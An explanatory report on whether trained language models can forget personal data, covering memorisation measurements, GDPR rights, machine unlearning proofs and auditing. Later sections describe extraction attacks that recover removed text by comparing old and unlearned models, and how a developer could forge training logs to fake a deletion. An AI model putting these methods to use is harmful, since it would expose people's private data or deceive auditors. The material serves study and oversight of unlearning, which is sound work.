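# Should AI systems forget? Personal data in trained models and its effect on later oversight

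## What it means for an AI model to keep or forget data

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, much of it copied from the public web. That writing contains personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as names, addresses, illnesses and job histories. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and leaves traces of this material in them. Deleting the original files afterwards does not change the weights.

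This fits badly with data protection law. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law assumes data either has or has not been deleted. Someone can find a record in a database, correct or erase it, and confirm the change, but a trained model has no equivalent operation. The question is how much this hinders people who later want to correct what a model produces about them, withdraw permission to use their data, or check what a developer did with it.

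### From text to weights

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." An untrained model fills the gap more or less at random, but after training on a lot of text it favours "right", "around" or "back".

In between, the same few operations repeat. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a quantity called the loss measures how poorly it did: the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. The software then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This list of sensitivities is the gradient, *g*. Finally every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers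 the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

θ(new) = θ(old) − α·*g*

where θ stands for all the weights together and α for the size of the step.

Each training step computes its gradient from a batch of many documents. In Pythia, a family of open research models, a batch held about two million tokens, so a forum post of 150 tokens made up less than a ten-thousandth of the batch. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split the effect of a step exactly. The change in the loss on any passage is the sum of one term for each document in the batch, plus terms for the momentum of earlier steps and for a routine shrinking of the weights. Each document affects many weights, and thousands of later steps change the same weights in response to other documents.

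People generally can't open a model and point to the place where a post is stored. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) contrast models with a text file on a computer, for which one can point to particular 1s and 0s. They add that even the people who build models rarely know what a model has retained or where.

Training data can remain in a model even when it is spread across the weights. Lemley and Cooper gave the open model Llama 3.1 70B the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and took the most probable token at every step. The model produced the text of the first *Harry Potter* book, word for word. Encoding particular training examples in the weights, as opposed to general patterns, is called memorisation, and getting a model to output such an example is called extraction. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, stress that memorisation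 happens during training and that the output only reveals it. OpenAI states that its models "do not store or retain copies" of training data. That is a fair description of the format, since there is no file inside the model, but it is too strong as a description of the content. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics. Most of what training produces is generalisation, and how often models memorise has to be measured.

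Eichin and colleagues found that memorisation in Pythia is spread unevenly through the whole network, peaking in the lower layers. Setting a very small set of weights to zero stopped the models from reciting the memorised passages in their sample and barely changed their predictions on other text. This does not show that one person's record can be deleted, because it disabled recall for the sampled passages as a group, and in the smaller models much of that recall depended on a single shared component. The researchers add that the effects on other predictions remain unclear.

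### Where one post can persist

Ilse Moran is an invented person who lives in Cork. In 2019 she wrote on an epilepsy forum, under her own name, about having a seizure at work. Another member replied, wrongly, that Moran had once caused a car crash. Some years later she deleted her post and the forum removed the whole thread.

Her situation is fairly common. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large image dataset scraped from the web, confirmed 168 résumés in a small sample of the dataset. Most may have been posted before generative AI was popular, so their owners probably didn't expect them to be used to train models.

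The forum's deletion clears its own database but not the copies that others took earlier. One of those copies may be in Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web that many AI developers draw on. Its director, Skrenta (2025), explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that the archive's published files are immutable. After a removal request, the organisation can only filter the address out of later crawls and hide it in its public search tools, so a developer who downloaded the files in 2020 still has the thread. A contract can extend deletions to copies held by other companies. O'Brien (2025), in *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI*, reported that when the forum company Reddit sued the AI developer Anthropic over alleged scraping, Reddit's chief legal officer said its licensing deals with other AI companies let it enforce users' right to delete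 their content. Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims. Ilse's forum had no such deals.

If the developer finds the thread in its training corpus and deletes it there, future models will not train on that copy, but the existing model's weights will not change.

Other companies may also have the weights. They take a finished model, train it a little further for customer support or for summarising documents, and pass the result along. Graßhoff and colleagues call these derived versions "models in the dark", because firms in the chain typically know little about anyone more than one step away. Whatever the original weights encode about Ilse can pass into each derived version and so reach another company. If her data is later deleted from the original model, the derived versions keep anything they encode about her until the companies using them replace their models.

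Chat logs also store personal data. Suppose Ilse's cousin pasted the thread into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to ask for advice. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a conversation that the user deletes disappears from the chat history at once and from the company's back-end storage within 30 days, and will not be used to train future models. However, Anthropic may keep chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its usage policy. If the cousin had allowed training on the chats, the data also remains in models already trained and in training runs under way. As with the corpus, ordinary deletion removes the data from the log but not from the weights.

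Last, many chatbots look things up while they answer, using a search engine or a document store that the operator has attached. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the thread sits in such a store, someone can find it and remove it, and the next answer won't use it. This is the one place close to the model where deletion works as people expect. The French data protection authority, CNIL, warns in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that this setup also causes confusion, because a person may believe that a model contains data about them when the answer came from another part of the system, perhaps one that a different company runs.

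### The rights, and what each kind of oversight needs

In the EU, Ilse's claims rest mainly on four provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. The other three are in *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected (rectification). Article 17 gives a right to erasure on listed grounds, including withdrawn consent, a successful objection and unlawful processing, with exceptions that include freedom of expression and legal claims. Article 21 lets people object to processing based on public interest or "legitimate interests", and the controller (the organisation that decides why and how the data is processed)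 must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override the objector's interests. Whether these provisions apply to a model's weights depends on whether the weights contain personal data in the legal sense, which is contested.

Ilse never gave an AI developer consent to use her data, so she has no consent to withdraw. OpenAI, for instance, relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for using personal information in training data, so she can object to that use instead. Her cousin, who turned on a training setting and might turn it off again, is closer to the case described in Article 7(3), which covers withdrawal of consent. Objecting and withdrawing consent require much the same of a model.

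In this report, correction means changing what a model produces about someone when it is false. Ilse wants the model to stop producing the crash story, so the developer has to find out what it produces about her in response to many different wordings. The training corpus is a poor guide because, as Graßhoff and colleagues note, a model may not have memorised a record that was there, and it may generate a claim that no record contained. If the model made up the crash story, there is no record of it to delete. Anthropic promises a reasonable effort to correct false personal data in outputs but warns that the complexity of language models may sometimes make correction impossible.

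A person who withdraws consent or objects is asking for their data to stop being used, whether or not the model ever repeats it. To comply, a developer has to link the person to their records in the training data and those records to the model's weights, and both links are weak. Anthropic does not tie personal data in its training material to particular individuals, and asks people who complain for screenshots, prompts or web addresses. CNIL considers that developers today generally cannot identify everything a model has memorised about a person unless that person supplies more information.

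An audit establishes from outside what data a developer trained on and whether it carried out a promised deletion. One tool is membership inference, a test that estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training data. But even in principle, the weights may not show whether a record was used. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of fitting a straight line to points that already lie exactly on one. If a point is removed and at least two remain, refitting gives the same slope and intercept, so nobody can tell from them whether the missing point was ever used. Researchers have shown that different datasets can likewise lead to identical models. An auditor will therefore often want records of the training itself. Oversight rules can leave auditors without some of these records, because CNIL does not require a developer who cannot identify people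 in its training data to keep that data just to answer those people's requests.

### Four things called forgetting

If a developer accepts Ilse's objection, the training data *D* splits into the part to be removed, *F* (the forget set), and the rest, *D* ∖ *F* (the retain set).

The simplest response is to train a new model from scratch on *D* ∖ *F*. Data left out of training cannot influence the weights. But retraining is enormously expensive because the developer discards all the earlier computation, and it excludes only the data in *F*. If *F* contains Ilse's post but misses three replies that quote it, the training data still mentions the seizure.

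Exact unlearning achieves the same result as full retraining with less computation. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so retraining on *D* ∖ *F* can produce a range of models, some more probable than others. An unlearning procedure is exact if its results follow that same distribution. In the best-known scheme, SISA, the developer splits the data into *N* parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, which takes roughly 1/*N* of the computation of full retraining. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, developers cannot add this scheme to a model that was trained in the ordinary way, so they have to set it up beforehand.

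Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to bring the model close to a retrained one. For some methods, there is a proof that the probability of unlearning producing a model in any given set is at most e^ε times the probability of retraining doing so, plus a small δ, and that the same bound holds with unlearning and retraining swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. Most methods for large language models have no such proof. They take a few training steps that raise the loss on *F*, usually with further training on *D* ∖ *F* to preserve the rest of what the model learned, and then test whether the model still produces the unwanted material.

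Output suppression leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a filter or an instruction to refuse to keep information from appearing. (Bogen and colleagues define suppression more broadly, to include retraining a model to steer it away from certain outputs.) Output suppression is cheap and quick, and CNIL accepts robust filters where retraining would be disproportionate. But a filter that blocks Ilse's name next to the word "epilepsy" has to contain her name and her illness. Partly for this reason, CNIL prefers a general rule against outputting personal data over a blacklist of people who complained, which might help an attacker identify them.

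Removing data from a model and suppressing its output are not substitutes for each other. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a certain phone number may still generate it from what it encodes about phone numbers in general. Filtering a model's output does not remove any data the model has retained.

### The dispute

Supporters of an enforceable right to be forgotten by models argue that developers created the problem by choosing to train on data about people they could not later find. If developers can refuse a request by saying they cannot identify the person in the weights, the right fails where the data has been used most extensively. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of that excuse would be a dangerous loophole. They also cite legal scholars who hold that Article 17 entitles a person to full retraining, since it is the only method with a proven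 guarantee.

Critics doubt that deleting personal data from a model's weights helps the person much. It may require an entire training run, and the model may still infer the same fact from other people's data. Deletion can also damage unrelated abilities and remove material that filters and safety monitoring need to recognise what they should catch. CNIL gives some weight to cost. A developer may in principle refuse a public figure who asks to be erased from a large language model, but a company whose insurance model reveals the details of someone's claim must in principle offer a solution. Liu suggests that paying people for the use of their data may sometimes serve them better than unlearning it.

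Whether a filter is enough depends on what one thinks is wrong with keeping Ilse's data. If the problem is that strangers can learn about her by asking a chatbot, a filter that is hard to get around solves most of it. But a filter doesn't stop the company from continuing to use what she wrote after she objected. If that is the problem, the developer would have to remove her data from the weights in a way that someone else can check.

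## What can be proved about deleting data from a model

The developer needs a definition of successful deletion before anyone else can check that Ilse's post has been removed. Researchers nearly always compare the altered model with one that never trained on the post. This comparison has led to strong proofs of deletion for simple models, but there are very few for large language models, and some results show that certain kinds of evidence can never prove deletion.

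### The comparison with retraining

Exact unlearning has to produce the same models as retraining on *D* ∖ *F*, the training data without the forget set, and with the same probabilities. If *A* is the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure, this means that for every set *S* of possible models,

P[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ∈ *S*] = P[*A*(*D* ∖ *F*) ∈ *S*].

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) stresses that agreement on a finite set of prompts doesn't establish this. A model could answer a thousand questions about Ilse just as a retrained model would, then recite her post in reply to the next one.

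The approximate version allows some slack. For every set *S*,

P[unlearned model ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[retrained model ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same must hold with "unlearned" and "retrained" swapped. The number ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio: at ε = 0.1 one can exceed the other by about 10%, and at ε = 1 it can be 2.7 times as large. The number δ is a small extra allowance. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, describe it as a ceiling on the probability that the ratio bound fails.

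Suppose an investigator examines a model and guesses whether it ever trained on Ilse's post. Suppose also that the investigator wrongly says yes for 5% of models retrained without the post, and that δ is negligible. At ε = 0.1, the investigator can say yes for at most 5.5% of the unlearned models, hardly better than guessing. At ε = 1, the limit is just under 14%. At ε = 3, it is about 95%, so the guarantee excludes very little at this error rate. For small ε the guarantee is very strong, because it covers every test anyone could run on the model, including tests nobody has invented yet.

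Requiring the new weights to be close to the retrained ones isn't enough, because close weights can still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give a counterexample using a linear model in which each training record controls its own weight, and that weight is zero if the record was absent. An unlearning method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't zero knows the record was there.

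Work on language models often uses a weaker standard. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as bringing the model's output probabilities as close as possible to those of a retrained model. That is a sensible engineering goal, but it puts no bound on how far the two sets of probabilities may differ.

Differential privacy applies the (ε, δ) bound to training itself. A training procedure is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any set of results under one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability under the other, plus δ. Guo and colleagues point out that a developer who trains this way already meets the removal standard when a request arrives. The developer can leave the weights unchanged, because no single record could have changed the distribution of results by much.

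The protection weakens as it has to cover more records. To cover ten removals at a given ε, Guo and colleagues had to train their private models at a tenth of that ε. If Ilse's post and three replies that quote it count as four records, the ε that covers all of them is four times the ε for one. Differential privacy also does not carry out a removal request, as Xu and colleagues note, so Ilse's post would still be in the corpus and could be used in the next training run.

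Deletion does not require differential privacy either. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new case the label of the most similar stored one. It depends completely on individual records, yet its operator can remove one exactly by erasing it from the list. Deletion is hard when training has mixed the records together.

### Models for which deletion has a proof

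Guo and colleagues worked out a method for linear models, which make predictions from a weighted sum of their inputs. With the usual penalty on large weights, the training loss of such a model is convex: plotted against the weights, it has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point, and training finds that point. Taking a record away changes the shape of the bowl a little and moves the lowest point. The method estimates the new position with a Newton step, a calculation from the slope and curvature at the old one:

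*w*(new) = *w*(old) + *H*⁻¹Δ.

Here Δ is the removed record's contribution to the gradient, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. If the model fits a line by least squares, the step gives exactly the same parameters as retraining. In other linear models, the parameters differ slightly. The difference shrinks as the dataset grows, but its direction can still reveal information about the removed record. To hide this information, the developer adds a random term to the loss during the original training. Each later removal uses up part of a fixed error budget, and the developer must retrain when none is left.

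In one experiment, on photographs of scenes, Guo and colleagues set ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, but the model could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, and each removal took less than 1/250 of the computation of a retraining run. The guarantee covered only the data used to train the linear model, which was the last layer of the system. It did not cover the billion Instagram images used to train the neural network that produced that layer's inputs. In a language model set up this way, the guarantee would not cover Ilse's post.

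The method had to correct the model's weights most when deleting unusual records. In a test on handwritten digits, misshapen 3s and 8s required the largest corrections and typical ones the smallest.

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) defines deletion capacity as the largest number of records that an unlearning method can remove, with its (ε, δ) guarantee intact, while the model's expected error on new data stays within a chosen distance of the best achievable. For convex losses, the paper gives a method whose capacity grows as *n*/*d*^(1/4), where *n* is the number of training records and *d* the number of weights. It also shows that the general guarantee from differentially private training grows only as *n*/*d*^(1/2). With a million records and 10,000 weights, and ignoring constant factors, the first rate allows 100,000 removals and the second 10,000.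 A method that responds to actual requests can therefore remove more records than one that protects every record in advance.

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, then determined how much capacity the differentially private route can achieve. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) improved on the other route, with a capacity that does not shrink as the number of weights grows. It also pointed out that the 2021 method needs memory proportional to *d*² to run.

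### Why the proofs stop short of large neural networks

These results assume a bowl-shaped loss. The loss of a large neural network has many valleys, and the one where training ends depends on the starting weights and the order of the batches. A document in an early batch can affect where thousands of later steps lead. A Newton step estimates how the bottom of the current valley moves when a record is removed, but it can't show that retraining without that record would have ended in the same valley. Guo and colleagues listed removal from models with non-convex losses as "unsupported".

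The size of the table *H* is a separate obstacle. It has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10²¹ numbers for a model with 70 billion weights, and the method also has to invert it.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, count a handful of methods that now have a guarantee for non-convex losses. One, rewind-to-delete, goes back to an earlier saved version of the model and continues training without the record. Its proof assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, but developers of language models train on one batch at a time.

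Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tested whether unlearning methods meet the definition. They trained a model many times, each time including a random half of some candidate batches, and then unlearned that half. From the resulting model, they guessed which batches it had trained on. The more often the guesses are right, the higher the lower bound they give on ε. On small images and Shakespeare's text, the lower bounds were very small for methods with a proof and often above 50 or 60 for methods without one.

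At ε = 50 the factor e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, so the definition offers no protection in practice. The methods that did badly included raising the loss on the forget set and training further on the retain set, which are the usual steps in unlearning for language models. An audit can refute a claim of deletion by finding a high bound, but it can't prove the claim by finding a low one, because a better test might give a higher one. The auditors also knew the starting weights and the order of the data, which outsiders rarely know.

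To delete records from a trained model, a developer may need to keep more than the model and the records to be removed. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) showed in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that different datasets can produce the same model yet require very different models once the same records are removed.

Suppose a "model" is just the highest value in its training data. The datasets {10, 9} and {10, 2} both give 10. If someone withdraws the 10, retraining gives 9 in the first case and 2 in the second, but the old model and the request alone don't provide enough information to tell which is right. Radić and colleagues conclude that models designed for this kind of unlearning may have to retain more information about their training data than ordinary training does. A developer who deletes the corpus early to protect people's privacy may therefore be unable to carry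 out their later deletion requests.

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, respond by changing the definition of unlearning. They argue that the usual definition guards against an unrealistic attacker, one who might hold all the remaining training data. Theirs requires protection only against someone who obtains what the system still stores, so a system that stores and uses fewer records has less to undo. Their exact algorithm covers linear classification, with a generalisation to other classifiers, so it doesn't yet help with a language model that has used the whole corpus.

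### The price of never memorising

Training models that never depend much on any single record might avoid these problems, but Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that for some kinds of data, such models must be less accurate.

The theorem is about classification, in which a model assigns a label to each example. Feldman measures memorisation of example *i* as the probability that the model gives *i* its recorded label after training on the full dataset, minus the probability that it does so after training without *i*. If these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the score is 0.85. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.5.

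Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on 1,000 patients. Most have common conditions, but there are also 100 uncommon conditions, each found in one patient in 1,000, and 100,000 very rare conditions, each found in one in a million. On average, about 37 of the uncommon conditions and 100 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once in the data. If the model learns the right diagnosis from each of these 137 patients, and could not have inferred it from the others, its accuracy on future patients rises by about 3.7 percentage points. Almost all of that gain comes from the 37 patients with uncommon conditions. The other 100 add about a hundredth of a point, because very few future patients will have the same conditions.

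A condition that appears once looks the same in the data whether its true frequency is one in a thousand or one in a million. A learner therefore can't pick out only the useful 37, and has to memorise the one-in-a-million cases too to get the gain.

Feldman's example uses 50,000 data points from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common group is a tenth as frequent as the first. About 17% of the data points are the only one from their group. Each data point that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. If the model doesn't fit the single examples, its error is about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible model, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common classes.

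The argument assumes that the frequencies have a long tail, with a substantial share of the data in groups that have a frequency of around 1/*n*. It also assumes that the learner does not know beforehand which groups are common and cannot infer a rare group's label from the rest of the data, and that learning one example helps with others in its group. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. However, Feldman cites later experiments with Zhang in which removing memorised images from standard datasets significantly reduced accuracy, so the effect also occurs in practice. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

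The theorem has limited bearing on deletion requests because it concerns a general policy of not memorising rare examples. In Feldman's example, failing to fit one data point lowers accuracy by about a thousandth of a percentage point, which is a poor reason to refuse Ilse's request. The loss would fall mainly on cases like hers, though, and could become noticeable for people with epilepsy if many of them withdrew their posts. The theorem also covers only labels. It might explain why a model needs to memorise that an unusual description refers to a seizure, but it does not show that the model needs Ilse's name. However, Feldman mentions later work which found that, for some natural kinds of data, near-optimal accuracy can require memorising information about the entire example.

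### What the weights can and cannot prove

Suppose the developer announces that Ilse's post is gone from the model and gives a regulator the model's weights as evidence. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that the weights can't prove whether the post was removed.

The argument starts from a training log, which contains the weights saved after each step and the batch that produced them. A verifier can repeat a step and check that it produces the next saved weights. Because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, the verifier has to tolerate a small discrepancy, *r*.

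In the simplest form of training, a batch affects the weights only through its average gradient. Averages over large batches cluster tightly. If μ is the average over the whole population of documents, σ² the spread of the individual gradients and *b* the number of documents in a batch, then

P[batch average differs from μ by *r* or more] ≤ σ²/(*b*·*r*²).

With σ² = 1 and *r* = 0.1, the limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 documents and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. Two batches that both fall within *r* of μ are within 2*r* of each other, so either could replace the other in the log at that tolerance. If the developer finds a substitute for every batch that contains Ilse's post, the new log describes a training run that never used the post but ends at exactly the same weights.

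Thudi and colleagues proved that when documents are drawn independently from one source, the probability that such a rewriting exists approaches 1 as the batches grow, however small the tolerance. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, they found substitutes for batches of 1,000 images with discrepancies of around 10⁻⁶.

Training with the post and training without it can therefore produce the same weights, so a developer could claim to have deleted the post "without modifying the model at all". Thudi and colleagues conclude that an outsider can audit only the claim that the developer ran a particular procedure designed for auditing. This objection doesn't apply to the (ε, δ) definition, because it describes how a procedure behaves over many possible runs. But a certificate based on this definition is of little use unless someone verifies that the developer used the certified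 procedure.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the discrepancies that honest recomputation produces in four small models and compared them with those left by the known methods of forging a log. When a forger replaced a whole batch, the discrepancies at standard precision were at least 10,000 times the largest honest ones, so a verifier who knows how large honest discrepancies are would notice the forgery.

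The margin was much smaller when the forger replaced one example in a batch of 100 and the model trained in a low-precision number format, and in some of those cases the forgery was no larger than the noise. A language model's developer who wanted to hide one forum post would be closer to this case, because the post is a tiny part of its batch. The largest model tested had under six million weights, so the result for models thousands of times larger is unknown. The noise in honest training also varies with the hardware, so a verifier who sets the tolerance on the wrong machine may reject an honest log.

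*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that the datasets that could serve as forgeries make up a very small part of all possible datasets, and that this part shrinks as the tolerance tightens. An accidental match is therefore unlikely, but a dishonest developer would be searching for one on purpose. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to check that a computation was done correctly without seeing its data, and adds defences against two known forging methods.

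All these replies help a verifier who has the log or takes part in the procedure, but not a regulator who has only the weights. Thudi and colleagues warn that even a verified computation may not be enough, because the developer could run it on the substitute batches. An auditor would also have to control where the data came from.

### Holding both the old and the new model

An auditor who follows this advice will want to keep the models from before and after the deletion. Keeping both creates a problem even when the developer has correctly retrained the model from scratch.

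Suppose ten people report their salaries and someone publishes the average, €40,000. One person withdraws, and the average of the remaining nine is €38,000. The second average is calculated without the salary of the person who left, but anyone with both averages can work out that salary: (10 × €40,000) − (9 × €38,000) = €58,000.

Wu and Pang (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that something similar happens with language models. They used the models from before and after exact unlearning together to extract text that the developer had removed, and demonstrated the leak on a simulated dataset of medical diagnoses. They suggest that unlearning may increase the risk to the people it should protect. This is consistent with the definition of exact unlearning, which limits what the new model reveals by itself, not what someone can learn by comparing it with the old one.

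Approximate unlearning has the same weakness. Wu and Pang assumed that the attacker already knew how the removed text began. *TRACE* (2026) did not assume this, but it gave the attacker the full weights of both models. On one benchmark, it recovered 90% to 96% of the removed samples in full when tested against six common unlearning methods on a version of Llama 2. The experimenters had first trained the model specifically on the benchmark's texts, so a single post in a vast corpus may well be harder to recover.

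Only someone who has both versions of the model can exploit the leak. If a company keeps its weights private, only its own staff and an auditor may have both, and the company can restrict access to the old copy. If the weights are public, everyone who downloaded the old model still has it. Publishing a new version without Ilse's post could help those people work out what she asked the developer to remove.

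## Measurements of what models memorise

A developer can define deletion by comparison with a retrained model and still not know how much of Ilse's post the old model retained. Researchers try to measure this by experiment, but their results vary a great deal with the text they look for, the prompts they use and what they count as a match.

### The standard test

To test for memorisation, a tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 38 words of English) of a 100-token passage from its training data. The model continues with the most probable token at every step, and the passage counts as memorised if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard measure in research and in developers' reports on new models.

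Ilse's post is 150 tokens long, so a tester could start from 51 different places in it. But the tester needs the text, which Ilse deleted, so nobody can run the test unless someone finds a copy, for instance in Common Crawl.

Carlini and colleagues produced most of the early findings. In 2021 they extracted hundreds of training passages word for word from a language model using only queries, and some were rare or sensitive. Their follow-up study found that extraction increases with model size and with how often a passage is repeated in the training data, as Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. Longer prompts also extracted more text. The trends for size and prompt length still hold on average in newer models, though individual texts can be exceptions.

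### From yes or no to a probability

Chatbots usually pick at random among the more likely tokens, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. The standard test for memorisation checks only one of them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B would continue the passage word for word about once in seven tries, but the standard test misses this because a slightly different continuation is a little more probable.

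The probabilistic version of the test computes the chance of the exact continuation. If *p*₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first correct token, *p*₂ the probability of the second once the first is in place, and so on, then

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀.

Running a 50-token passage through the model once gives the probability of each token given those before it, so the tester doesn't have to collect any replies. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole passage, and it stays large only if nearly every token's probability is close to 1. If each token has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%.

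The tester can then work out how many attempts an extraction would take. The chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the passage appears at least once with probability *q* or more if

*n* ≥ log(1 − *q*) / log(1 − *p*).

If each attempt has probability *p* = 0.01 of extracting a passage, a 90% chance of success takes log 0.1 / log 0.99, or about 229 attempts. That is far more than a curious neighbour would make by hand, but a simple script could make them all. At *p* = 0.001 the number is about 2,300.

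### Books in open models

Cooper and colleagues ran the probabilistic test on 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. The researchers picked 100 books at random and the other 100 deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which produced about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. A window counted as extracted if the model had a probability of at least 0.001 of producing its second half.

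On average the models had memorised very little. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. About 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book lay in passages that the model would produce at least once in a hundred attempts, and 43% in passages that it would produce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, the corresponding figures were 0.38% and 0.12%.

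How much of a book is memorised depends as much on the model as on the book. At the one-in-a-hundred level, the older Llama 1 65B covered about 25% of *Harry Potter* and Pythia 12B only 0.4%. Larger models don't always memorise more. At the stricter level, the small Pythia model covered slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did. Ilse therefore can't conclude much from a developer's statement that its model memorises less than 1% of its training data. Even if the statement is true, her post may be part of what the model memorised.

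Exact matching also misses much of the memorised text that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk* counts continuations that differ from the original by up to five token edits. There are too many to check individually, since swapping at most two tokens in a 50-token passage already allows more than a trillion variants. The method therefore keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are within five edits of the original. This sum is a lower bound on the total probability, because the search may drop some close matches.

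The researchers tested this on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus. The standard test extracted 0.61% of them, the exact probabilistic test 1.42%, and the near-verbatim version 2.57%. Rates were close to zero on 5,000 newer Wikipedia passages that the model had not trained on. The gap between the methods grew with model size, so the standard test undercounts most in the largest models, which also memorise the most.

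Many of the near matches differ from the original only in the spacing around a dash. For personal data, it matters which tokens change. Text with a missing comma would still reveal Ilse's seizure, but a few changes to the name could attribute it to someone else.

### Why a test needs a control

A model can also produce text that it never trained on, if the text is predictable enough. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that producing a passage does not prove that a model memorised it. People can get a language model to output almost any string, and a model that correctly adds two numbers may never have seen that sum.

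Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, accept the problem but think a comparison solves it. In one example, they consider a published method that searches for an unusual prompt to make a model produce a given sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the method succeeded on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but the method's success is not evidence that it did.

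Their remedy is to run the same test on matched controls: passages of the same kind and length that the model cannot have trained on. Suppose the tester scores 999 controls and then the passage in question, where the score is the probability *p* from above. The tester computes

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (999 + 1).

If the passage ranks above every control, the result is 1/1,000. A passage that had not been in the training data would be a draw from the same pool as the controls and equally likely to take any rank, so it would come top by chance at most once in a thousand times.

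The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B this way on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When asked for the next ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages it had trained on. The test's false-positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was what one would expect from predictable text. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single control passage that turned out to be in the training data.

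This is awkward for privacy, because most of what people want removed is short, and a model can often guess a phone number or an email address from its general pattern. To show that a model memorised that Ilse has epilepsy, a tester would have to compare its output about her with its output about similar people who were not in the training data, because a single alarming reply could be a guess.

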